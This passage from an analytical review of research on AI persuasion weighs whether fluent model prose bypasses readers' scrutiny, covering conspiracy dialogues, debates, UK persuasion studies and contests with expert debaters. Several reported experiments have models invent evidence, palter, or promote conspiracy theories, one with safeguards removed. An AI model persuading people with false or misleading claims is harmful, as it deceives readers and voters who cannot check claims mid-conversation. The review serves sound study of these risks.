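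The result did not replicate. Andrew Meyer, Shane Frederick and colleagues pooled the original experiment with 16 attempts to repeat it, covering more than 7,000 people, and reported in 2015 that the hard fonts had no effect on how many puzzles people solved. They also found no benefit among people of different ability or in different settings. The hard fonts slowed people down slightly, but there was little sign that they used the extra time to reason.

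The claim that fluent AI text switches off critical thinking has lost its most direct experimental support, because researchers can no longer cite the font experiment as evidence. Easy reading may still make people less careful, but there is little reason to expect that people would check a chatbot's answers more carefully if the answers were harder to read.

The failure doesn't undermine the illusory truth effect, because that effect doesn't depend on people thinking less. Some versions of the worry also remain untested. The puzzles measure whether people reject their own first answer, which may differ from checking somebody else's. And the experiments compared normal print with hard-to-read print, so they don't show what happens when well-organised prose replaces ordinary prose.

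### Longer explanations from chatbots

Experiments on AI text have to vary something other than print, and in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) varied the length of a model's explanation. Participants saw a question with the model's answer and explanation, then estimated how likely the answer was to be right. Some questions were multiple-choice on academic subjects, and others were trivia. The models were GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 and GPT-4o, which are all well out of date now, but the study is mainly about the participants.

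The researchers used a score called the AUC to measure how well participants told right answers from wrong ones. It is the chance that people were more confident in a randomly chosen right answer than in a randomly chosen wrong one, so guessing gives 0.5 and perfect judgment gives 1. Participants scored about 0.6 when they read the models' ordinary explanations, while the probabilities that the models internally assigned to their answers scored between 0.75 and 0.78. The explanations therefore left out much of the information in those probabilities about which answers to trust.

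In a second experiment, with 179 people, Steyvers and colleagues had the models write explanations of different lengths. The shortest versions gave no reasons and said only something like "I am sure that the answer is [A]." Short explanations were typically 24 to 34 words long, and long ones 64 to 115. Participants were more confident in an answer when it came with a short explanation than with no reasons, and most confident when the explanation was long. Yet the long explanations did not help them see which answers were right. The AUC was 0.54 for the long explanations and 0.57 for the versions without reasons, and the statistical test favoured no real difference.

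This looks more like a general rise in credibility than a loss of scrutiny, because people told right answers from wrong ones about as well as before. But they did this so poorly in every condition that their scores had little room to fall. Most participants didn't know enough to judge the academic questions. They chose the model's answer 82% of the time. When they overruled it, they were right 33% of the time, while the model's answers to those questions were right 39% of the time, so it was sensible for them to defer to it. The researchers also deliberately included many questions that were hard for the models, which were right only 50% to 63% of the time. Someone with an accurate idea of how these models usually perform would therefore have been overconfident in the answers, however they were worded.

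Apart from any difference in prose, a long explanation gives more reasons than a short one and usually makes more claims that a reader could check. Persuasion experiments suggest that the number of claims itself affects how persuasive a text is. Readers have some reason to trust a source more if it can explain its answer, but a language model can explain wrong answers too.

Participants were less confident when an explanation began with "I am not sure" than when it began with "I am sure". Steyvers and colleagues then kept only the ratings in which the stated confidence matched the model's internal confidence, to simulate a model that hedges when it should. In these ratings, participants told right answers from wrong ones better than with the ordinary explanations. That fits Kubsch's view that people's judgment works but chatbots give them poor cues.

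### Whether model prose is easier to read

Readability formulas suggest that chatbots' prose may not be easier to read than what people write. Carrasco-Farré (2024), in *Large Language Models are as persuasive as humans, but how?*, reanalysed an experiment by Anthropic in which people rated their agreement with a claim before and after reading an argument for it. Arguments by Claude 3 Opus, then one of the leading models, were about as persuasive as arguments by people. Carrasco-Farré scored both with the Flesch-Kincaid formula, which estimates how many years of American schooling a reader needs:

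grade = 0.39 × (words per sentence) + 11.8 × (syllables per word) − 15.59.

Claude's arguments averaged 13.26 for reading difficulty and the human ones 12.16, and Claude used a more varied vocabulary. If people were persuaded mainly by easy reading, Claude should have done worse. However, the gap is small enough that one extra syllable in every eleven words would produce it. Claude's arguments also contained more moral language, which could have offset any loss of persuasiveness from the longer words. Carrasco-Farré suggests that the complexity may even have helped, by leading readers to think harder or to see the argument as more substantial, but the experiment didn't measure how hard they thought.

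Readability formulas that count syllables don't measure how well a text is organised. *Communication Styles and Reader Preferences of LLM- and Human-authored COVID-19 Information Explanations* (Zhou, Venkatachalam and colleagues, 2025) compared 1,498 fact-checks that professional organisations wrote about false COVID-19 claims with three language models' fact-checks of the same claims. The models' articles again scored as harder to read. The researchers then gave 99 people pairs of articles of similar length, without mentioning AI. People preferred the model's article for clarity in 62% of the ratings, and for completeness and persuasiveness in almost the same share. Participants described the models' articles as well organised, calm, professional and quick to get to the point, and found some of the human articles scattered or angry.

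So readers can find a text clear even when the formula rates it as difficult. The formula still has some use, since people were more likely to prefer a model's article for clarity when it had a lower grade score. But asking readers is a better way to judge how fluent a text feels than counting syllables, and the readers in this study mostly found the models' prose easier.

This doesn't show that the prose misled them. The articles were meant to debunk false claims, so readers who believed a sound article would have been right. The participants compared two articles and never reported whether they had changed their minds. Zhou and colleagues did not check the articles' accuracy, though they note that citing reputable sources made the models seem professional even when the citations were wrong or invented. They also left out most of the human articles to match the lengths. Professional fact-checks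 averaged 765 words, but the comparison used only those between 250 and 400 words, which may not have been the professionals' best work.

### Changing the style but not the content

Very few experiments on AI text have varied the style while trying to hold the content fixed. Akpinar, Avula and colleagues (2026), in *LLM or Human?*, come close. They took the abstracts of 150 machine-learning papers from before ChatGPT's release and had a small model, Llama 3.1 8B, rewrite each abstract and also write a new one from the full paper. The 69 readers, most of whom had or were working towards a doctorate, rated the rewritten abstracts highest, including for trustworthiness. They rated the abstracts written from the full papers lowest.

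Polish may therefore have increased trust somewhat, but it can't have been enough on its own, because the same model wrote the least trusted versions. Readers seem to have liked it best when the model polished a summary written by people who knew the work. The rewriting also changed more than the style. The model had instructions to write 150 to 200 words and to state the aims, results and main conclusions, so a rewritten abstract could have been more informative than the original. The researchers didn't plant errors in the abstracts, so we can't tell whether the polish would have made mistakes harder to spot.

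The readers could not reliably tell which abstracts the model had written or edited, but they judged an abstract more favourably when they thought a person had written it. Experiments that label the source may therefore understate how favourably people judge unlabelled AI prose.

In *How Persuasive Could LLMs Be?* (2025), Raffini, Macori and colleagues had 62 students read ChatGPT essays about robot carers for the elderly or the four-day working week. The essays on robots were coherent but formulaic, and most followed the same six-paragraph plan. Students often accepted the benefits the essays described, but their ethical worries tended to persist or even grow, so the smooth writing didn't stop them from objecting. Because nobody read a rougher version, the study can't show how much the smoothness affected their views.

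Raffini and colleagues also cite Yoo and colleagues, who found that people often see AI answers that use many rhetorical devices as more credible, even when the answers are wrong. This finding is closer to what the claim predicts, but rhetorical devices may make correct answers more credible by just as much.

*Plausibility as Failure* (Oliveira, Zagalo and colleagues, 2025) provides the most direct report of people checking less. Evaluators judged answers from several models over three rounds. As the tasks became denser, they relied more on surface features and accepted well-written wrong answers as credible. But denser tasks are also harder and more tiring to check, and the researchers changed the rating method between rounds. The study had no clumsily written versions of the same answers for comparison, so we can't tell whether the evaluators missed the errors because the writing was good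 or because the work had become too difficult.

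## Persuasion experiments: how far beliefs move and what moves them

A conversation with a language model can shift beliefs several times as far as printing a statement more legibly does. Persuasion experiments measure the size of this shift, and some also vary how the model argues, which helps identify what causes the shift.

### Conspiracy theories

*Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2024) tested whether people who believe a conspiracy theory change their minds when they hear good answers to their own reasons. The researchers suspected that believers had rarely heard such answers. Psychologists had long thought these beliefs nearly immune to evidence, because believers seemed to hold them out of a need for control or certainty. The study asked Americans to describe a conspiracy theory they believed and the evidence for it. OpenAI's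 GPT-4 Turbo condensed each description into a statement, which the participant rated from 0 (definitely false) to 100 (definitely true). Participants, who all knew they were talking to an AI, then exchanged three rounds of messages with the model over about eight minutes. In the treatment group the model argued against the theory, starting from the participant's own reasons, while in the control group it discussed something unrelated.

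Belief fell 16.8 points more in the treatment group than in the control group in the first study, and 12.3 points more in the second. After the conversations in the first study, 27% of the treatment group rated their theory below the midpoint of the scale, compared with 2% of the control group. The effect had not faded two months later. Belief also fell among people who called the theory extremely important to them, though less than among others.

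The two effects are 1.15 and 0.79 standard deviations, which is very large for persuasion research. This is partly because the researchers kept only people who rated their theory above 50. Opinions vary less within that group than among the public, so the same shift in belief equals more standard deviations.

The original analysis also contained mistakes. Phelan, who handles communications for the journal Science, explains in *Editorial Expression of Concern on 2024 Research Article* that the screening rules in the paper did not match those in the code, and that a merging error had put stray rows into the public data. Costello and colleagues released corrected data in September 2026. The main analyses now cover 2,044 people instead of 2,190, and belief still falls by about 20% of its starting level. In Retraction Watch's *Science flags paper that found AI chatbots help debunk conspiracy theories*,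 the political scientist Brendan Nyhan says he and his students have reproduced the results in two of their own experiments. The main finding looks secure, although the point estimates above predate the correction.

A follow-up experiment, *Just the facts*, tested what made the conversations work. Each of its 1,297 participants had one of eight versions of the conversation with GPT-4. The model still reduced belief when participants knew it was trying to change their minds, when they were told to debate it, when it wrote concisely, and when it offered facts without otherwise trying to persuade. It failed to reduce belief in only one version, where it tried to persuade people without giving counterevidence.

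This result is strong evidence against the idea that fluent prose alone can change beliefs. GPT-4 presumably wrote as fluently without facts as with them, yet beliefs did not move when it left them out. If the eight groups were equal in size, however, each had only about 160 people, so the experiment could have missed a small effect. Facts may also persuade better in good prose than in bad, but the experiment did not test this, because none of the eight versions presented the same facts in clumsy prose. Participants who felt persuaded mostly credited the model's rational, evidence-based approach, but people swayed by the prose would probably have said the same.

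Trust in machines doesn't seem to be necessary either. *Dialogues with Large Language Models reduce conspiracy beliefs*, an experiment with 955 people, found that the conversations also reduced belief when people thought they were talking to a human. Trust may still help, because people who trusted AI more changed their minds more in the original study. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) found in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* that models could also strengthen conspiracy beliefs, so models don't persuade people only when they argue for the truth.

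### Contests with ordinary people

If fluent prose gave models unusual influence over readers, they should persuade people better than ordinary writers do. Early comparisons gave mixed results. In *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* (Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2025), 900 people held short written debates with either another participant or GPT-4 on questions such as whether students should wear school uniforms. In half of the conditions, the opponent could see the participant's age, gender, ethnicity, education, employment and political affiliation.

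When GPT-4 had this information, the odds that participants would agree more with their opponent were 81% higher than in debates between two people without it. Odds of 1.81 to 1 correspond to a probability of

1.81 / (1 + 1.81) = 0.64,

so GPT-4 was the more persuasive opponent about 64% of the time, leaving out ties. The margin of error runs from about 56% to 72%. Without the personal information, GPT-4 did slightly better than people, but the difference could easily be due to chance.

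GPT-4's success in these debates can't have come from length or easy reading, because its texts were shorter and harder to read than the human ones. The researchers had told it to write only one or two sentences at each stage. It relied more on logic and factual knowledge, while people told more stories and expressed more support. Participants recognised it as an AI about three times in four. Those who thought they were debating an AI agreed with it more, but Salvi and colleagues point out that people may have guessed "AI" because the arguments were good.

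*A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (2025) pooled studies that directly compared messages from models and from people. The average difference was 0.02 standard deviations in the models' favour, with a margin of error from −0.05 to 0.09. If opinions have a standard deviation of 25 points, the average difference is half a point, and the top of the margin is about two points. An average near zero can hide real differences between settings, and the pooled studies used older models. Still, if polish alone were very persuasive, models should have had a visible lead over the untrained writers that many of these studies used. *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (Liu, Salvi and colleagues, 2025) did report such a lead, even over people with money at stake.

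### What makes a model more persuasive

Comparing models with one another reveals more about the cause, because nearly all of them write fluently. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments in which British adults discussed one of 707 political issues with one of 19 models. The work involved the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that studies risks from advanced AI. The preprint reports 76,977 participants, while Simon gives 42,000 for the British study, possibly because many people took part more than once. Conversations lasted nine minutes on average and shifted opinion by 9.4 points in the average condition.

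Larger models were slightly more persuasive, with each tenfold increase in the computing used to train a model adding about 1.6 points. Post-training mattered more. In this stage, the developer takes a model that has learned from a large body of text and trains it further to respond in particular ways. OpenAI released two versions of GPT-4o about seven months apart, and although they are thought to be the same size, the newer one was 3.5 points more persuasive. It was also more persuasive than GPT-4.5 and Grok-3, which were probably much larger.

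Hackenburg and colleagues tried two ways of training models to persuade. Training models to imitate about 9,000 of the most persuasive earlier conversations had no detectable effect. The second method used 56,283 conversations to train a separate model to predict how much a reply would change the user's mind. At each turn, the persuading model drafted at least 12 replies and sent the one with the highest predicted effect. This added 2.3 points to the persuasiveness of open models, whose weights anyone can download, but only 0.6 points to that of commercial ones. It raised a small model, Llama 3.1 8B, from about 6 points to about 9, making it about as persuasive as the older GPT-4o. A persuasive manner should be fairly easy to copy, so the failure of imitation is a slight reason to doubt that manner was what persuaded people.

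The experiments also randomly assigned each model one of eight strategies. Telling the model simply to be as persuasive as possible produced a shift of 8.3 points. Telling it to supply facts and evidence produced a shift of 10.6 points, the most of any strategy. Two techniques from research on political persuasion did worse than the simple instruction: moral reframing, which puts an argument in terms of the listener's own values, and deep canvassing, which relies on sympathetic listening and sharing personal experiences.

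Giving the model people's initial opinions, their reasons and in some cases their demographic details made it only 0.4 points more persuasive on average, and no method of using this information added more than one point. That seems to conflict with the debates, where GPT-4 clearly beat people only when it had personal information. The British estimate is much more precise, so the debates may have overstated the benefit by chance. Choosing the right argument for a person may also matter more when a model can write only two sentences than when it has room for many arguments.

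The more persuasive models made more claims. When instructed to supply information, the newer GPT-4o made over 25 fact-checkable claims per conversation, compared with fewer than 10 under the other strategies. Across strategies, each additional claim was associated with another 0.3 points of persuasion. Hackenburg and colleagues estimate that the number of claims explains 44% of the variation in persuasiveness among all their conditions, and 75% among commercial models. This evidence is only suggestive, because the correlation between claims and persuasion is based on eight strategies and has a very wide margin of error, from 0.05 to 0.99. An instruction to supply facts could also change which arguments a model chooses, not just how many claims it makes.

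The number of claims could also explain why conversations were more persuasive than single messages. The single messages were about 200 words long, so a nine-minute conversation had room for many more claims.

Elections are a harder test, because most voters have already heard a lot about the candidates. In *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*, Lin, Czarnek and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned people to talk to a model that supported one of the two leading candidates in the 2024 US presidential election or the 2025 elections in Canada and Poland. They report that the conversations changed preferences between candidates more than video advertisements usually do. But advertisements usually change preferences very little, and the psychologist Tom Stafford describes the American shifts as small.

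According to a press release from Nature Asia (2025), facts and evidence, including arguments about policy, persuaded voters more than arguments about the candidates' personalities. Participants knew that the model would try to persuade them, so the persuasion did not depend on hiding its purpose. However, they could know this without knowing which of the model's claims were wrong.

### More claims, less accuracy

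The British experiments also tested whether the claims were true. A model with access to web search scored each claim from 0 to 100 for accuracy. On a sample of claims, its scores correlated at 0.84 with those of professional fact-checkers. The researchers counted scores above 50 as accurate, and 81% of the claims met that threshold.

The changes that made models more persuasive also tended to make them less accurate. When the newer GPT-4o was instructed to supply information, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% otherwise. Assuming 25 claims per conversation with this instruction and 10 without it, the instruction roughly doubled the number of accurate claims, from about 8 to 16, but more than quadrupled the number of inaccurate ones, from about 2 to over 9. The most persuasive combinations of model, strategy and training shifted opinion by an estimated 15.9 points, and almost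 30% of their claims were inaccurate.

Inaccurate claims were probably a by-product of this persuasiveness rather than its cause. Once Hackenburg and colleagues accounted for the total number of claims, the number of inaccurate ones no longer predicted persuasion. They also told one model to make up information, which didn't make it more persuasive, but this test was weak because the instruction raised the share of inaccurate claims by only 2.5 percentage points. The inaccuracies may arise simply because a model asked for a lot of evidence runs out of good evidence and adds worse evidence.

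Models that supported right-wing candidates made more inaccurate claims in all three countries that Lin and colleagues studied, even though the models were instructed to be truthful. Someone could therefore use a model to mislead voters without asking it to lie. In a comment quoted by Nature Asia, Chiara Vargiu and Alessandro Nai suggest that persuasion by AI can exploit "imbalances in what the models 'know'".

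In *Language models are persuasive*, Stafford (2025) draws an optimistic conclusion from both studies. He writes that there are no "Words of Power" that unlock a citizen's mind, and that models persuade as people do, by citing evidence and making arguments. The comparison of strategies supports him, since facts did better than the psychological techniques. But people were responding to what the model presented as evidence, and much of that was wrong in the most persuasive conditions. Stafford expects people to stop trusting models that mislead them, which would require them to notice that they had been misled.

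### Contests with experts

By 2026, better models were clearly more persuasive than even skilled humans. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) ran four experiments with 18,978 conversations. Participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal, discussed it in writing with a persuader for about 14 minutes, and rated it again. The researchers did not tell them whether the persuader was a person or one of several leading models, including versions of Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok. A control group chatted with a model about a non-political topic.

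The five groups of human persuaders differed in skill and preparation:

| Persuaders | Number | Skill and preparation | Shift compared with control (points) | AI's lead (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random laypeople | 132 | None; a £10 bonus for the top tenth | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Selected laypeople | 87 | Among the best of 1,154 entrants in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | Typically about 10,000 conversations in their careers; a week's notice of the issues | 6.9 | 5.9 |
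| Elite debaters | 56 | At least a semifinal in a major international competition; about 8 hours of paid research | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Coached elite debaters | 43 | The same debaters after about 8 hours of coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The debaters included four world champions. They chose the issues and were paid more for a conversation when they did better relative to the AI. All the groups except the random laypeople also competed for prizes of up to £1,000. None of the 275 people in the first two experiments had an estimated effect as large as the models' average. Among participants who initially opposed the proposal, 48% supported it after talking to a model, compared with 24% to 34% after talking to a person, depending on the group.

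For the coaching, debaters used a tool built around the AI that had beaten them. They could talk to it, read its instructions and see how far each of their earlier conversations had shifted opinion. They could also see what the AI would have written at any point in those conversations. Afterwards, they wrote 19% more words per message and made 54% more claims. Their persuasiveness rose by only about one point, which could be due to chance.

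The last two rows of the table understate how much the debaters improved with coaching because they use different averages for the AI. The AI's 4.6-point lead over elite debaters is based on the models' average across three experiments. The debaters trailed the models in their own experiment by 6.0 points before coaching and 4.1 points after.

The researchers then limited the AI to close to the debaters' speed and message length. Normally it answered in less than a second and wrote 294 words per message, while debaters took about 90 seconds to write 54. In the constrained version, the AI's replies took 92 seconds and averaged 55 words. Its lead over the coached debaters fell to an estimated 0.0 points, with a margin of error of about 1.7 points either way.

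In the fourth experiment, the researchers measured donations. They gave each participant a £1 bonus, and a persuader then tried to get the participant to donate some of it to Save the Children. The persuader was either Claude Opus 4.6 or one of 18 canvassers from a firm that had raised more than £800,000 for the charity. Compared with the control group, people gave 21.3 pence more after talking to Claude and 6.6 pence more after talking to a canvasser. Claude persuaded more people to give and got larger gifts from those who did.

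For this experiment, the researchers instructed Claude to explain what a donation would achieve, because earlier work had suggested that information-dense arguments are better at changing opinions than at prompting political action. Participants rated Claude above the canvassers on all seven persuasive tactics in a questionnaire, including some it had not been instructed to use. These ratings may partly reflect a general feeling of having been convinced, as Hackenburg and colleagues acknowledge, so they are weak evidence of which tactic worked.

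Canvassers presumably speak more than they type in their usual work, so a written chat may have kept them from using some of their skill. The ban on pasting text may also have slowed all the human persuaders, who could have used prepared answers in a real campaign. The results therefore show that models are better at this kind of written conversation, but not how they would compare with someone on the doorstep or a trusted friend.

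### Volume or polish

Hackenburg and colleagues attribute most of the AI's lead to claim density, the number of fact-checkable claims, true or false, that a persuader makes in a conversation. The normal AI made about 37 claims per conversation and the constrained AI about 12. Removing the constraint increased persuasion by 4.2 points, although both versions kept people talking for about the same number of turns.

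The constrained AI presumably wrote just as grammatically and confidently as the normal one, so a difference in polish can't easily account for those 4.2 points. Participants' ratings fit this explanation. The constraint lowered their ratings of the persuader's arguments and of how much they had learned by nearly 12 points each, but lowered their ratings of how well the persuader understood them and how enjoyable the conversation was by only six or seven. They also found the constrained AI more human-like, but this did not make up for its messages having less substance.

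A confident tone doesn't explain the AI's lead either. The models used fewer intensifying words than the human persuaders, though they hedged less. When the researchers adjusted for both differences, the lead did not shrink.

Across 13 groups of conversations, including both human and AI persuaders, the number of claims accounted for 89% of the differences in persuasiveness. It predicted persuasion better than the number of words did, which suggests that people were not simply impressed by length.

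However, the constraint changed more than the number of claims. A 300-word reply has room for an introduction, an ordered series of points and a conclusion, all part of linguistic fluency, while a 55-word reply has room for only a point or two. The constrained AI was also slow, and the speed of an instant answer may make it seem expert. To isolate the effect of the number of claims, researchers would need replies that were equally long, fast and well organised but contained different numbers of facts.

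The researchers' own figures also suggest that claims are not the whole story. If 1.6 extra claims amounted to a 54% increase, coached debaters went from about 3.0 claims per conversation to about 4.6. The constrained AI made about 12, or 2.6 times as many, but the two were equally persuasive. Tripling the AI's claims from 12 to 37 was worth 4.2 points. If each doubling is worth the same amount whoever is arguing, the constrained AI should have beaten the coached debaters by

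4.2 × ln(12 / 4.6) / ln(37 / 12) ≈ 3.6 points.

That is well outside the margin of error around the tie. The calculation is rough because the researchers fact-checked only some of the conversations, but it suggests that debaters persuaded more per claim. Perhaps they picked better arguments or answered objections more directly. The success of the concise conversations in *Just the facts* also suggests that a few well-chosen facts can be persuasive.

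### Arguments or a cue

Even if the number of claims explains the AI's lead, it is unclear whether people thought about those claims. Hackenburg and colleagues offer three explanations that their data can't distinguish. Each claim might add a little to the case, as evidence should. A longer list might be more likely to include the one argument that convinces a particular person. Or people might take many arguments as a sign of a strong case, without weighing any of them.

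The first two explanations fit the central route of the elaboration likelihood model, and the third fits the peripheral route. If the third is right, a text full of information can still bypass critical thinking, because readers count its arguments instead of evaluating them.

Accuracy made surprisingly little difference. The total number of claims explained 89% of the differences in persuasion, and the number of accurate claims explained 75%. The proportion of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate was almost unrelated to whether participants felt it had lied or made things up (a correlation of 0.05). Participants also felt they had learned as much from inaccurate claims as from accurate ones.

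These findings support one part of the claim about fluency, that false statements persuade as well as true ones, but they don't show that people stopped thinking. A participant might follow an argument carefully and still accept a false statistic, because nothing in the conversation shows that it is false. People may also hesitate to accuse a courteous partner of lying, which would weaken any correlation with suspicion. The AI's lead over human persuaders was larger among participants who knew less about the issue, at 7.0 points compared with 5.4 among the better informed. The less informed may have been worse at spotting errors, but more of the information would also have been new to them.

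Getting people to think harder about a message doesn't clearly make it more or less persuasive. *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025) found that conversations designed to encourage such thinking were not clearly more persuasive than generic messages about divisive American issues. This result is hard to interpret, because thinking about an argument can lead people to appreciate its strengths or find its faults, and the two effects may have cancelled out.

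### How long the effects last

How long a change in belief lasts is an indirect clue to how people were persuaded. In the psychology of persuasion, opinions formed through careful thought tend to last longer than those based on cues. The conspiracy study fits careful thought, since belief stayed down for two months. Shifts in political opinion faded faster. In the 2025 British experiments, between 36% and 42% of GPT-4o's effect remained after a month, and Lin and colleagues found that roughly a third of their effect remained after more than a month. This difference may arise because voters keep hearing arguments from both sides, while someone who gives up a conspiracy theory may not hear much more about it.

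In September 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues recontacted the participants from their contests with experts, five to ten months after the conversations. Among the 2,782 people who rated their opinions again, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 points to 0.4, which is indistinguishable from zero. When donors and non-donors from the charity experiment got a new £1 bonus about four and a half months later, neither Claude nor the canvassers had any detectable effect on how much they gave.

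The remaining effect of 1.9 points is small, but it makes it less likely that people were clicking carelessly or telling the researchers what they seemed to want to hear, since such people would have had little reason to give slightly different answers months later. Because the effect decays, a single conversation may matter much less than how often people talk to models, but these experiments did not test whether the effects of repeated conversations add up.

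Hackenburg and colleagues also use the decay to ask whether the AI had overwhelmed people's scrutiny. Its long, rapid messages may have left participants less opportunity to counterargue than a debater's short, slow ones. If so, the changes in opinion it produced should have faded faster. They did not appear to, as 14% of the AI's initial effect remained, compared with 5% of the human persuaders' effect.

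This is weak evidence against the idea that the AI bypassed critical thinking. The margins of error are wide enough that the AI and the human persuaders could each have kept up to about a quarter of their effect, so the AI's could still have faded somewhat faster. The researchers also had not planned the follow-up analysis in advance. At most, the comparison shows that people thought about the AI's arguments as much as about a human persuader's. That may not have been very much, since more than four-fifths of the AI's effect faded.

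## Tests of whether people scrutinise what a model tells them

If people check what a model writes, the model should persuade them more easily of true claims than of false ones. Researchers have tested this. If true and false arguments are equally persuasive, readers may not have checked them, or they may have checked but lacked the knowledge to find the fault. To interpret such a result, it helps to know whether people are less persuaded when the evidence they see is weaker, and how often they object.

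### The case for a conspiracy and the case against

In four experiments with 3,996 Americans, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues found that models can strengthen conspiracy beliefs. They asked each participant to name a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, and kept only participants who rated its truth between 25 and 75 out of 100. They then randomly assigned a model to argue for or against the theory, so the people who heard each side were similar. In three of the experiments, the instructions allowed the model to invent evidence. An automated fact-check rated 91% of the theories false.

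The experiments used versions of OpenAI's GPT-4o and, later, newer models from several companies:

| Model | Rise in belief after the case for (points) | Fall in belief after the case against (points) | False claims in the case for |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o with safeguards removed | 13.6 | 12.1 | 26.5% |
| Standard GPT-4o | 11.9 | 12.9 | 22.8% |
| Standard GPT-4o, told to be truthful | 4.6 | 11.0 | 5.9% |
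| Claude Opus 4.6 | 23.2 | 17.1 | 40.7% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 16.1 | 25.3 | 88.6% |
| Grok 4 | 20.9 | 18.5 | 82.1% |

When the models were allowed to lie, truth had no consistent advantage. In the first two experiments, the gap between the two sides was small enough to be due to chance. OpenAI's safeguards rarely stopped the standard GPT-4o from trying to promote the theory, which it did in 97% of the conversations where it was told to.

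Participants also rated the model more highly when it was misleading them. In the first experiment, they rated the strength of its arguments at 4.11 out of 5 when it argued for the conspiracy theory and 3.84 when it argued against it. They also said it gave them more new information and was less adversarial when it argued for the theory, but they rated it about equally unbiased in both cases. Costello and colleagues suggest that a conspiracy theory seems more informative because it is surprising. When arguing against the theory, the model also had to contradict people who found the theory partly credible.

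True arguments produced large changes of belief more often than false ones did, which the averages don't show. In the first experiment, 16% of those who heard the case against the theory moved by 40 points or more, compared with 7% of those who heard the case for it. False arguments more often convinced people that the theory might be true, while true arguments more often led them to abandon it. Careful thought could produce that difference, but Costello and colleagues noticed it only after looking at the data. It did appear again in their last experiment.

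### What happened when the model had to tell the truth

In the third experiment, the researchers told standard GPT-4o to use only accurate and truthful arguments. Its arguments against the theories stayed about as persuasive as before, while its arguments for them lost roughly two-thirds of their effect.

Part of the loss came from the roughly 15% of conversations in which the model should have promoted the theory but didn't, often because it started listing accurate facts and ended up arguing against it. Belief fell by 14.4 points in those conversations. But even when the model did argue for the theory, its effect was only 64% as large as when it was free to lie.

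This second loss is some of the best evidence that people were weighing what they read. With or without the instruction to be truthful, GPT-4o wrote about 1,250 words per conversation, made about 12 concrete, checkable claims about the theory, and presumably wrote just as fluently. If readers had been responding to polish, length or the number of claims, they should have found the case for the theory about as convincing as before, but they found it less convincing when the evidence was worse.

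The comparison isn't conclusive. The averages for words and claims cover both sides of the argument, so the case for the theories may have become thinner without the averages showing it. Costello and colleagues also recruited the two groups separately, and the average age was 59 in one and 48 in the other. A model told to be truthful may also sound less certain.

The model could mislead people even with accurate claims. In the quarter of conversations where its claims were most accurate, its arguments for the theory still raised belief by 10.7 and 11.5 points in the first two experiments, and by 5.1 points when the model had to be truthful. Costello and colleagues call this paltering, which means using true statements to create a false impression, for instance by leaving out context. To resist such an argument, a reader would have to know what the model had left out.

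These results suggest that participants scrutinised the model's claims but lacked the knowledge to refute them, more than that they failed to scrutinise them at all. Participants had chosen theories they were unsure about, so few would have known enough to refute an invented document or statistic. Costello and colleagues similarly conclude that people "cannot audit veracity mid-conversation". However, the experiments did not measure how hard participants tried to evaluate the claims.

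### Corrections and public posts

After hearing the case for a theory, participants read a notice saying that the AI might have used false information. They then talked to a new instance of GPT-4o, which rebutted the false claims one by one. This lowered belief in the theory by 19.2 points in the first experiment, to 5.8 points below its starting level, and by 15.4 points in the second, to 3.2 points below.

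So people had not become attached to what the model told them, and they responded to good reasons for giving it up. But they had not found the errors themselves. The correction came immediately and from another persuasive model, while most people whom a chatbot misleads will not be told they were misled or see a rebuttal.

The fourth experiment, with 1,272 participants, tested whether people would pass on what they had come to believe. Participants wrote an imaginary social media post about the theory before and after the conversation, and rated how likely they would be to share it. After a model argued against a theory, the proportion willing to post in support of it fell by 23.9 percentage points, and the proportion willing to post against it rose by 22.2. After Claude, Gemini or Grok argued for a theory, the proportion willing to post in support rose by 4 to 9 points, but none of these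 increases was clearly more than chance. GPT-5.2 mostly argued against the theories even when told to promote them, and belief fell by 14 points as a result.

People therefore seem to set a higher standard for what they say in public than for what they privately rate as likely. The difference appeared even among participants whose belief had not moved in the direction the model argued for. Costello and colleagues suggest that people are careful because sharing falsehoods can damage their reputation. That would be a kind of vigilance, but someone might keep quiet about a theory simply to avoid the embarrassment of being wrong, without checking whether it is true.

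The four experiments also bear on Maynard's speculation that sophisticated users are more vulnerable. Frequent users of AI changed their views less than other people did, while people who trusted AI more changed theirs more. But the measure combined movement towards the theories with movement away from them, so the result is evidence that frequent users were harder to persuade in general, not that they were better at telling true arguments from false ones.

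### A quiz with money at stake

Quiz questions have right answers, so researchers can measure how much a false argument lowers people's accuracy. Liu and colleagues paid 888 people for each correct answer in a ten-question quiz with two options per question. The questions covered trivia, common illusions and forecasts. A fifth of the participants worked alone. The rest chatted with a persuader, either Claude 3.5 Sonnet or another person who was paid when participants followed their advice. For each question, the persuader was randomly assigned to argue for the right answer or the wrong one. Participants knew that their partner might be a human or an AI, and that its input "may or may not be helpful".

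Participants followed Claude 89% of the time when it argued for the right answer and 46% of the time when it argued for the wrong one. At least part of this gap arose because most people already leaned towards the right answers, not because they could tell good arguments from bad. Those working alone got 70.2% of the answers right. Accuracy rose to 82.4% when Claude argued for the right answer and fell to 55.1% when it argued for the wrong one. Human persuaders had smaller effects, raising accuracy to 78.0% and lowering it to 62.4%.

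To separate the force of Claude's arguments from what people already knew, it helps to convert these figures to odds. The odds of a right answer were

70.2 / 29.8 = 2.4 for people working alone,

82.4 / 17.6 = 4.7 when Claude argued for the right answer, and

55.1 / 44.9 = 1.2 when it argued for the wrong one.

Honest arguments doubled the odds, and dishonest ones roughly halved them. By this rough calculation, Claude was equally persuasive whether it was right or wrong. A second experiment used DeepSeek v3 and some different questions. The same calculation gives a factor of about 1.7 for honest arguments and 2.2 for dishonest ones, so honest arguments again had no advantage.

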